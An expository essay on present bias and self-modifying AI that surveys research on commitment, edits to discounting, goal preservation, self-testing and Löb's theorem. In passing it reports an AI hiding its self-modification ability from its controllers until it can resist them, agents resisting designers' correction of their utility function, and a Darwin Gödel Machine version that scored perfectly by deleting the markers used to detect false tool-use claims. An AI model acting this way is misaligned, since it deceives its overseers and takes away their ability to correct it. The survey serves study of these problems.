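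With the chore, knowing herself helps. If she is naive, she keeps thinking that tomorrow's effort, counted at half, is less than today's, so she puts the chore off until it takes 20 units of effort. If she is sophisticated, she realises on the second day that she would put it off on the third too. Waiting would then mean 20 units of effort, which she counts as 10, so she does the chore that day for 7. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that sophistication generally reduces procrastination but makes people do pleasant things too soon.

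The sophisticated woman would leave the bottle with a friend until the fourth day if she could, because 20 units later count as 10 today and drinking the wine today is worth only 4. If she were naive, she would see no need to, since she already expects to wait.

### A commitment that fails

A partly naive person may see that she needs a commitment but choose one that is too weak. Suppose a visit to the gym takes 12 units of effort on the day and gives her 15 units of better health later. Her β is 1/2, but she believes it is 3/4. Looking ahead, she wants to go, because 15 is more than 12. On the day, the benefit will count as only 7.5, so she will stay at home. She expects to, because even with a β of 3/4 the benefit would count as only 11.25, which is less than 12.

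She can sign a contract that makes her pay a penalty p if she doesn't go. The payment would leave her less to spend later, so the penalty is also subject to β. She will go if

β(15 + p) ≥ 12,

and she believes she will go if

β̂(15 + p) ≥ 12.

She calculates that a penalty of 1 would be enough, but it would take 9. She agrees to a penalty of 2 to be safe, but no higher, because she might fall ill on the day. When the day comes, the health benefit and the avoided penalty together count as 8.5, less than 12, so she stays at home and pays the penalty.

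Her partial self-knowledge has left her worse off than full self-knowledge or none would have. If she were fully naive, she would also have stayed at home, but without signing or paying anything. If she were sophisticated, she would have signed for 9 and gone to the gym.

She can infer from the failure only that her β is below 12/17, or about 0.71. If she lowers her estimate only that far, she will think a penalty slightly above 2 is enough, and she will fail again. She would learn faster by assuming that she is much weaker-willed than the evidence so far shows.

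### How far people mispredict themselves

Researchers can measure how well people know their own present bias by asking them to predict their choices and comparing the predictions with what they choose. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, did this with 100 people over seven weeks. Participants decided how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, immediately or on later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any later date, which gave an estimated β of 0.83.

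Their predictions showed little awareness of this. The individual estimates in the experiment's summary, posted on Rabin's website, imply that people understood only 9–18% of their present bias. At that rate, someone with a β of 0.83 would believe it was about 0.97 or 0.98. She would see little reason to bind herself, and any penalty she agreed to would probably be too small.

Augenblick and Rabin also found that people wanted 4–12% fewer tasks if they decided just after finishing some than if they decided just before. Tired people seem to assume they will still be tired on the day they are choosing for. An agent planning a commitment should therefore consider its state at the time.

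*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found more self-knowledge in a three-day online experiment. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, and predicted that they would choose 10% fewer. For effort, the estimates of β ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 and those of β̂ from 0.80 to 0.88, so participants seem to have foreseen more than half of their bias. But the separate estimates for effort and money were too imprecise to rule out either full naivety or full sophistication. People may also find it easier to predict their choices a day ahead than a week ahead.

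Cerrone and colleagues also review research that suggests two ways an agent might predict itself better. Fedyk (2024) found that people recognise present bias in others more readily than in themselves, so the woman with the gym contract might do better to ask what a friend in her position would do. Another study found that people who overstated how often they had been to the gym were less aware of their own time inconsistency. A program that kept and consulted an accurate log of its choices would avoid that mistake.

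It is harder to tell from people's commitments whether they know themselves. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered contracts in a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 participants. Many accepted, but about half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often. No single plan requires both, so some of them must have accepted for other reasons or chosen carelessly.

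Whether people took a contract also had little to do with how time-inconsistent they were, or thought they were. When the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for contracts fell. The woman at the gym shows one way this could happen. Once she learns that her β is 1/2, she can see that a penalty of 2 won't work, so she will refuse a contract unless it has a larger penalty.

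Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts left people worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would have changed their behaviour by the same amount more efficiently. These estimates depend on the assumption that people discount the future according to β and δ. The finding that people bought opposite contracts doesn't depend on that assumption, and it suggests that making a commitment isn't always a sign of self-knowledge.

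O'Donoghue and Rabin describe people who keep buying snacks in small packages although large ones are cheaper. These buyers may be protecting themselves from overeating, or they may wrongly predict each time that they won't want much. An agent that found many such purchases in its own record couldn't tell from those alone whether it had been wise or naive.

### Editing the discount instead

An agent that could edit its own preferences might not need penalties or friends. Suppose an AI discounts a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday it prefers to wait for the 30, but it can predict that it will take the 16 on Tuesday, so it has a reason to change its later behavior.

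Miller and Yampolskiy propose that it replace the discount with

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of days since it made the edit. The table shows the result if it makes the edit on Monday.

| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 | 30 |
| Tuesday, without the edit | 16/1 = 16 | 30/2 = 15 | 16 |
| Tuesday, with the edit | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 | 30 |

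Each day, t falls by one and m rises by one, so t + m always equals the number of days between the edit and the reward. Every later self therefore gives each reward the same weight the AI gave it on Monday, and the AI's preferences can't reverse just because time has passed.

The edit also lasts in a way that a contract may not. The woman at the gym would gladly tear up her contract when the day comes. After the edit, the AI doesn't want to undo it on Tuesday, because it now prefers the 30 and can see that restoring the old discount would make it take the 16.

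But the edit doesn't settle which self was right. If the AI waits until Tuesday to make it, m is 0 on Tuesday, and the edit locks in its preference for the 16. An edit on Monday also preserves the AI's particular impatience about that day. It would give up half of a reward to avoid waiting from Monday to Tuesday, but only about 1% to avoid a day's wait a hundred days later, because the weights are then 1/101 and 1/102. Economists who study present bias often avoid favouring any particular day. O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend judging people's choices with β set to 1, which removes the extra weight on the present.

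Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AI might not make the edit, at least at first:

1. It may be unable to, perhaps because its makers have blocked changes to its utility function to keep it working as they intended.
2. It may not want to. They compare it to someone who wants to marry a very charitable person but dislikes coming second to strangers. She could be happier without the dislike, and still feel that removing it would change too much of herself.
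3. It may be able to bind its later self in another way. It could make that self less intelligent or less well informed, so that the later self defers to the plan for fear of making a bad decision. This is dangerous if something happens that the plan didn't foresee.
4. It may be hiding its ability to modify itself from the people who control it until it is strong enough to resist them.
5. It may have something more urgent to do. If it is racing to claim resources in an expanding universe, even a few nanoseconds' delay would put some of them permanently out of reach.
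6. It may have no reliable measure of m. According to relativity, clocks run at different rates depending on their speed and on gravity. If the AI sent a copy of itself on a very fast journey, less time would pass for the copy, and the two could disagree about trade-offs when it returned.

The fourth and fifth reasons apply only to an extremely capable AI, and the sixth hardly matters to one that stays on Earth. The first applies to today's neural networks even if nobody blocks them, because they can't find a discount in their weights and replace it.

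Present bias could also delay the edit, because making the change takes effort now and brings benefits later. Miller and Yampolskiy describe a naive person who plays video games today because he expects to clean his room tomorrow, then puts it off again the next day. A naive AI could put off fixing its inconsistency for the same reason.

### Agents that leave their goals alone

An agent that has made its preferences consistent but can still edit them might replace its new utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows which agents would do this.

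In their model, the agent makes two choices at each step: what to do in the world, and which utility function or decision rule to use at the next step. It values each option at

expected value = E[u(what happens next) + γ · (value of everything after that)],

where E stands for the average over what might happen and γ is a constant discount factor between 0 and 1. Agents can differ in which utility function they use for u, and in whether they take account of how an edit will change their later behaviour.

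Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It gets rewards for winning, and it discovers a bug that lets it type a command to set its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it now gets an average of 0.5 a turn, that it would get only 0.1 a turn if it stopped caring about chess, and that γ is 0.9. Getting 1 every turn then has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The table compares its options from the turn after the edit onwards.

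| Agent | How it judges the edit | Value of playing on | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have later | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, expecting to play as before | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present function, foreseeing how it will play | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit because it will then count every outcome as perfect. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make this edit or some other harmful one by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses, because it sees that the edit would make it win fewer games.

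Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds for realistic agents in general. Such an agent evaluates possible successors by its present utility function, so it would not choose one that would do worse by that function. The same reasoning applies to the successor's successor, and so on. The agent can still make harmless edits, such as ones that speed up its calculations.

The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, can predict how it will behave afterwards, and always finds the best option. It also assumes that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world don't depend on whether it has edited itself. Even an agent that meets these conditions could cheat in other ways. The chess player, for example, might leave its utility function alone and tamper with the program that reports who has won.

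The constant discount factor matters too. The AI in Miller and Yampolskiy's example also judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how it will behave, yet it wants to edit itself. The two results are compatible because an agent needs to change itself to keep its present preferences only when its later selves would otherwise not share them.

This protects bad repairs as firmly as good ones. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen utility function. A realistic agent meant to learn better values by changing its utility function will want to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. A realistic diner who ranked mushroom first by mistake would likewise refuse to reconsider.

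### How small imperfections can grow

No real agent always finds the best option. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked whether Everitt and colleagues' result still holds when the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best available.

They considered four imperfections. The agent may have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or the wrong discount factor. Or it may have all of these right but choose options slightly worse than the best, by up to ε. They measured how much value the agent could lose from a given step onwards, compared with the best it could have done from there.

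Only imperfect choosing lets the possible loss grow over time. By step t it can reach

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

where 1/(1 − γ) is everything the agent could possibly gain.

The growth comes from discounting. At the start, the agent multiplies a loss at step t by γᵗ⁻¹. If its choice is within ε of the best option, the discounted loss is at most ε, but the undiscounted loss at that step can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. An agent whose choices are slightly worse than the best could therefore accept an edit that will make it behave terribly in the distant future, because it discounts that damage to almost nothing.

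For example, if ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent can gain at most 10, and at first it can lose at most a thousandth of that. The limit on its loss then doubles about every seven steps, and by step 67 it could lose all 10. If the agent couldn't edit itself, its choices would stay within 0.01 of the best at every step.

The other three imperfections cause losses that don't grow. With the same γ, an agent whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. It optimizes its slightly wrong function perfectly, so it never installs a successor that scores worse on that function.

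For self-repair, this suggests that a fixed mistake about one's preferences may do less damage in the long run than carelessness in choosing edits. But the theorem assumes that the agent keeps the same slightly wrong function. It doesn't cover an agent that estimates its preferences again before every edit and writes the new estimate into its code, where each error could add to the last.

Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, not predictions. They assume that the agent can make any edit at any time and that nobody corrects it. Someone who cares as little about the future as the discount factor implies has no reason to worry, since by that standard the total loss is at most ε. The danger arises when designers want the agent to behave well for years and use discounting only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute.

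### Changing by trial and test

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent can foresee what an edit will do. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an older design, would rewrite its code only after proving that the change would increase its expected utility. But proofs about one's own successor raise difficulties, and nobody knows how to prove much about a large neural network. Today's self-modifying systems instead make a change, test it, and keep it if the results are good.

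The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, rewrites the code around a language model, including the model's instructions and its tools for reading and editing files, but doesn't change the model's weights. The system keeps a collection of versions of itself. In each round, it picks one, gives it a record of problems it failed to solve, and has it propose and write a change to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the collection if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems in a standard test of software repair, compared with 20% for the first version.

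*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, describes a method for changing the weights themselves. The model reads a passage and writes study notes, such as a list of the passage's implications. It trains on the notes and then answers questions without seeing the passage. The researchers reward it for notes that lead to better answers, so it learns to write more useful ones. After two rounds of this reward training, it answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with about 33% when it trained on the passage alone.

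Neither system needs to understand its weights, because the first leaves them unchanged and the second changes them through ordinary training. An agent could try to repair its preferences in the same way. For example, a language model with a cycle among pizza toppings, like the diner's, could write hundreds of examples in which it chooses onion over mushroom, train on them, and check whether the cycle was gone.

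The training might also change other things. Zweiger and colleagues found that as their model learned new passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. A model that trained itself to prefer onion might likewise become less willing to eat mushrooms in soup, or change a preference unrelated to food. The test would reveal this only if it included those choices.

A test also rewards anything that raises the score. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers wanted to stop the model from falsely claiming to have used tools. They detected these claims using special markers in the text. Like the chess player who tampers with the report of who won, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers, which hid false claims from the check instead of preventing them.

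An agent that scored itself only by counting cycles could make a similar mistake. Suppose the model has the diner's preferences after she added olives to her list, with six choices among four toppings and two cycles. It could remove both cycles by always choosing the topping that comes first in the alphabet. Its new ranking (mushroom, olives, onion, pineapple) would be consistent but unrelated to its tastes.

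It could guard against this by also counting how many of its original choices stay the same. Reversing its preference for pineapple over mushroom removes both cycles and keeps five of the six choices, while the alphabetical rule keeps only four. This count favours the smaller change, but it covers only the choices in the test. A model could learn those answers without choosing the same way in other situations.

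An agent that tries many changes can also mistake luck for improvement. If 20 versions would each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and the agent tests each on 100 questions, the best score will be about 59% on average by chance. The agent would have to test the top-scoring version on new questions to find out whether it had really improved.

Even a careful test of its choices gives the agent only behavioural evidence about its new preferences. Suppose the model now picks onion over mushroom whatever the wording of the question or the order of the options, and its other choices haven't changed. It may have corrected a mistake, or it may have trained itself to stop choosing something it wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to the new choices as much as to the old ones, so the model can't tell which happened by running the test again.

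## Checking the result, and what reading the code would add

An agent that can't read its own code has to check a repair by judging its own behaviour. Suppose the pizza diner has decided to rank onion above mushroom, but on some Fridays she still orders mushroom. She thinks these orders are lapses she should suppress. Even if she is usually a good judge of her own tastes, she may be a bad judge of them on those Fridays.

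### When a reliable judge is wrong

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) examines this problem for beliefs. An agent is epistemically akratic when it believes something and also believes that its evidence doesn't justify it. In Agolli's example, an AI agent reads a software library's source code and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A reviewer with an excellent record finds no error but warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses the agent's reasoning accepts the warning, yet the agent keeps its conclusion. One natural rule, which Agolli calls the veto, is that the agent should drop any conclusion its self-assessment rejects.

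To test the veto, Agolli imagines 1,000 cases in which a reviewer has warned the agent about a conclusion. The reviewer is right nine times in ten, so 900 of the conclusions came from bad reasoning and 100 from good. The agent gains a point for each well-reasoned conclusion it keeps, loses a point for each badly reasoned one it keeps, and gets nothing for those it drops. Dropping them all would score 0 and keeping them all would score −800, so if the agent has only the warnings to go on, it should drop them all.

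But suppose the agent also has an internal signal, such as a confidence level, that is present in 95 of the 100 good cases and 45 of the 900 bad ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. Its self-assessment can't use the signal and relies instead on a separate, fallible check of the reasoning.

| Signal | Check | Good reasoning | Bad reasoning | Agent | Self-assessment |
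|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Passed | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Not passed | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Passed | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
| Absent | Not passed | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

The self-assessment correctly approves 40 conclusions and correctly rejects 880, so it is right in 920 cases out of 1,000. But the veto matters only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and in 57 of those the self-assessment is wrong. Obeying the veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

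This is a selection effect. Most of the self-assessment's correct verdicts are about the 836 bad conclusions in the bottom row, which the agent drops anyway. The agent resists a rejection only when the signal is present, and the signal is much more common when the reasoning is good. The disagreements therefore include an unusually large share of the self-assessment's mistakes.

The rejections are still useful, even though the agent does best by keeping conclusions that it continues to judge unjustified. Among the conclusions it keeps, 44 of the 101 it rejects in its self-assessment are bad, compared with 1 of the 39 it approves. If a thorough investigation lowers the score by 0.2 points, the agent should investigate the rejected conclusions before reporting them, but not the approved ones. When Agolli also scores the reports, the agent gets 123.8 points this way, compared with 100 if it reports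 everything it keeps without investigating.

Agolli also argues that a conflict doesn't show which side to repair. For example, two groups of 1,000 warned cases might each contain 100 good conclusions. In both groups, the self-assessment rejects everything and the agent keeps 140 conclusions. Of those, 95 are good in the first group but only 45 in the second. Letting the self-assessment veto these conclusions would lower the agent's score by 50 points in the first group and raise it by 50 in the second, although the pattern of disagreement is the same in both. Training the agent to make its conclusions and assessments agree wouldn't solve this, because the self-assessment could learn to approve whatever the agent keeps.

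Agolli chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so they aren't evidence of how often it does. The patchy evidence on introspection in language models makes it plausible that a model could use a signal it can't report. In one study Agolli cites, a classifier that read a model's internal states separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model's own assessment did (0.85 against 0.74, where 0.5 is chance). But a right answer can come from bad reasoning, and Agolli accepts that no study has yet found a system with the whole arrangement.

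### From beliefs to preferences

Agolli writes about beliefs but points to a precedent about action. In 2000 the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argued that acting against one's best judgement can be more rational than following it.

The argument applies to the diner's beliefs about her preferences. She may believe that she would enjoy onion more than mushroom tonight and be wrong. Suppose the kitchen sometimes burns its onions, and the smell puts her off without her noticing. She orders mushroom only on those evenings and records each order as a lapse. Her belief could then be right on most Fridays but wrong on nearly all the Fridays when she orders mushroom. If she forced herself to order onion on those evenings too, it would usually be burnt.

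To find this out, she would need a way to score her choices. Agolli can count 57 mistakes because each conclusion came from either good or bad reasoning. The diner could rate how much she enjoyed each slice and compare the ratings for her supposed lapses with the rest. But this works only if enjoyment is what she wants from pizza. If she is asking which topping she should want, there may be no further fact that makes one answer a mistake.

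The repair may also have changed how she rates her meals. If she trained herself to like onion, she may now rate onion highly because the training worked. Any successful change to her tastes could pass this test, including a bad one.

Even without a way of scoring, a disagreement between her order and her judgement still doesn't show which she should change. Someone can eventually find out whether a belief about software is right by inspecting the function, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that no number of further choices will settle the matter for preferences unless she assumes something about how she makes mistakes. She can still follow Agolli's advice to investigate before suppressing anything, for example by ordering a slice of each topping the next time she is tempted to lapse.

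### How a program can read itself

Code access might seem to run into trouble immediately, because a program that contained a complete description of itself would apparently have to be longer than itself. It can avoid this by building the description from a shorter piece of text, as in this instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

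Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. A program can produce its own source code in the same way and then run any computation on the copy.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version of this, called the recursion theorem. Give every program a number, and write φₑ for what program e computes. Let f be any computable procedure that takes the number of a program and always returns the number of a program. Then there is some e for which

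φₑ = φ_f(e).

For example, let f turn any program e into a program that stores e's code and searches it for preference cycles. By the theorem, some program e behaves exactly like f(e), so it searches its own code. Self-reference therefore does not prevent self-repair.

Having the code doesn't mean understanding it, though. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a description of a system's structure from a description of how it processes inputs, makes errors and responds to changes in itself. A file of weights provides only the first kind of description, but the paper argues that a self-improving AI needs the second.

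### Why no test works for every program

An agent with code access might want a checker that reads any program and determines whether the program's choices are transitive. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a checker that always gives a correct answer. The theorem applies to every property that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

Kleene's theorem gives a short proof. Suppose we had such a checker. We could then write a program that does the following:

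1. It obtains its own source code.
2. It runs the checker on that code.
3. If the checker answers "transitive", the program chooses onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion. If the checker answers "not transitive", it follows the ranking onion, pineapple, mushroom.

Whichever answer the checker gives is wrong, so the checker can't exist.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this construction to self-modifying programs. They consider an automatic gate that should approve an update exactly when it improves on the current program. An update can defeat the gate by running the gate on the update's own code, then performing badly if the gate approves and well if it doesn't. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but show that several natural workarounds also fail.

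A search that only has to return some improvement whenever a list of proposed updates contains one is still impossible in general, even if it can read the code that generates the list. A gate that flips coins can't be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update either. If it could, an ordinary program could go through all its possible coin flips, take the more common answer, and always be right, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for anyone to find an update that defeats it, but such an update still exists.

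An agent can still check particular programs, such as one that stores its pairwise choices in a table. If a program gives every topping a fixed score, picks the one with the higher score and breaks ties alphabetically, its choices are transitive whatever the scores are. An agent that could rewrite itself might adopt this form just to make the check easy. That would guarantee consistent choices but not good ones, since the scores could be wrong.

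An agent can also check any program that must answer within a set time by running it on every menu in a finite list. The contrary program can't defeat this check, because the check takes longer than the time limit. A program that tried to run the check on itself would run out of time before it could choose.

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so it always stops if we limit the length of its answers. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't prevent anyone from checking its choices among a hundred toppings when the question is worded one way. But people can word the same question in many ways. There are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and although most are gibberish, nobody could test all the sensible ones.

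Code access still improves the tests the agent can run. The agent can start a fresh copy of itself for each question, so no copy remembers an earlier answer. It can also save a copy of itself before the repair, which a person training herself to like onion can't do. After the repair, it can give both versions the same choices and restore the old one if the new one has changed in ways the agent didn't intend.

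### What a time limit hides

A check with a time limit can miss good behaviour that takes too long to appear. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true score. In the version below, a program has six tasks. At first it does all of them correctly, but too slowly for the test to count. Each update makes it do one task fast enough to count and another wrongly.

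| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the three updates was designed to deceive the gate, but a gate that measured the test score perfectly would still approve them all. A language model that repaired its preferences by testing only its quick answers could lose its more careful judgements in the same way. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

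Test scores can also be a poor guide to how well an agent will repair itself later. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. They found a mismatch between the agents' scores on programming tests and their potential for further self-improvement. An agent that always builds on its highest-scoring version may therefore miss a version that would have led to better ones.

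### Proof and Löb's theorem

Instead of relying on tests, an agent could require proof that a change is an improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works this way, and Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that we can prove things even about a system that modifies itself if its changes have to come with proofs. If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, it will never prove that a harmful change is an improvement.

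But the gate will miss some good changes. Showing that a new program is better may require showing that the old one would never have succeeded. If the old program fails because it runs forever, there may be no proof that it runs forever. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind must miss infinitely many improvements.

There is a further problem if the new program will also make its decisions by proof. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system that can express basic arithmetic and describe its own proofs, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states:

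If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

According to the theorem, a consistent T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it also proves.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ", or □ψ → φ. Such a sentence exists for the same reason that a program can obtain its own code. The proof also relies on three facts about T, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If T proves a statement, it also proves that it proves it. T can prove that this holds in general (□φ → □□φ). And T can prove that if it proves both an implication and its premise, it proves the conclusion. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The argument then runs as follows, with every step a proof in T:

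1. If ψ is provable, then so is □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If ψ is provable, then □ψ is provable too.
3. Together these give □ψ → □φ.
4. We assumed □φ → φ, so □ψ → φ.
5. This is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ.
6. T therefore proves □ψ, and with step 4 it proves φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

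The difficulty extends beyond arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like ψ. It proposes two alternatives that avoid this.

### From the theorem to the successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why Löb's theorem is a problem for an agent that wants to build or become a better version of itself. Suppose a program acts only when it can prove in T that the action serves its goal, and one possible action is to replace itself with a faster program that follows the same rule.

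1. The old program has to prove that everything its successor does will serve the goal.
2. It can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because the successor will find actions that the old program hasn't thought of.
3. It does know that the successor will act only after proving in T that the action serves the goal.
4. To approve the successor, it has to get from "T proves that this action serves the goal" to "this action serves the goal", for any action the successor might take. So it needs □φ → φ for every statement φ of that form.
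5. By Löb's theorem, if T proved all of these, it would also prove that every possible action serves the goal, including harmful ones.

The old program therefore can't approve a successor that uses its own standard of proof. It could approve one that uses a weaker system that T can prove sound. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, and after enough replacements the system might be too weak to prove much.

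Researchers call this the tiling problem, because they want an agent's good properties to repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes partial solutions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper also suggests letting the second agent think but not act, or restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

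The second step of the argument describes a general problem called Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It means reasoning about a mind, often a future version of oneself, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them and could be confident that it chose them to win. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares considered the same problem for agents whose future versions may be far more intelligent than they are.

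Löb's theorem is less of a problem for a single, limited repair. If the diner were a program and replaced three table entries with a ranking, she could check the new table without trusting anyone's proofs. The theorem would become an obstacle if she wanted to prove that her new self would go on making only good repairs.

Before proving that, she would also have to write down what counts as a good repair. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats tiling as one example of delegating to another agent, and points out that a human or an AI may not fully understand its own goals. The diner's code might contain her three preferences, but it wouldn't contain a rule for choosing among the repairs.

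### Learning about oneself without proof

An agent can avoid some of these problems by assigning probabilities to statements about itself. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a kind of reasoner that does this, called a logical inductor. Each day it assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved.

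We can think of these probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 70 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. This resembles protection against money pumps, but it only covers traders who can work out their trades reasonably quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this requirement.

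The statements can be about the reasoner's own probabilities. Write Pₙ(φ) for the probability it gives φ on day n, and consider any list of statements φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can generate efficiently, with lower and upper limits aₙ and bₙ that it can also generate efficiently. The self-knowledge theorem concerns the statement "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ". For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that:

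- if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the limits by more than δₙ, the reasoner gives the statement a probability above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside them by at least δₙ, the reasoner gives it a probability below εₙ.

If a logical inductor gives φₙ a probability of 70% every day, it will become almost certain that this probability is between 60% and 80%. Otherwise, a trader could check the price of φₙ each day and keep making money by betting that it was in that range. The theorem doesn't cover probabilities very close to either end of the range.

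A logical inductor can handle claims that refer to themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10am tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability is too high for it to be true, but if you become confident that it is false, your probability is low enough to make it true. A logical inductor given a series of such claims learns to assign them probabilities closer and closer to 80%. It can't predict whether the scanner will find a probability above or below 80%, but it assigns about an 80% chance to below.

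Logical inductors also trust their future judgement, in a sense that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned that it would later give a statement a probability above p, it would now give it at least about p. This can fail if the information is too exact. For example, if it knew that it would give the scanner claim more than 80%, it could conclude that the claim was false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the result for slightly imprecise information.

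These results show that an agent can have accurate beliefs about itself without contradiction. An inductor with a description of its own decision procedure could also learn simple regularities in its choices, such as always taking onion over pineapple, without working through every menu. But it would still have to decide which of those choices were mistakes.

The guarantees are also a long way from practical use. They hold in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known limits on how long this takes are poor, so an agent that has to repair itself this year can't rely on its errors vanishing in time. Their algorithm also uses resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions.

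### Agents that have no reason to change themselves

Recent work on tiling uses probabilities and expected utility instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define an agent as trusting another agent, or its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent given the chance. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

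They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, meaning that each agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $10. If it lands tails, she gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once you see heads, paying loses you $10. An agent that would refuse at that point has a reason, before the toss, to modify itself into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it doesn't need this modification.

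Demski and colleagues first prove that an agent choosing its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the two are equally good. But they find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance has no later decisions to trust.

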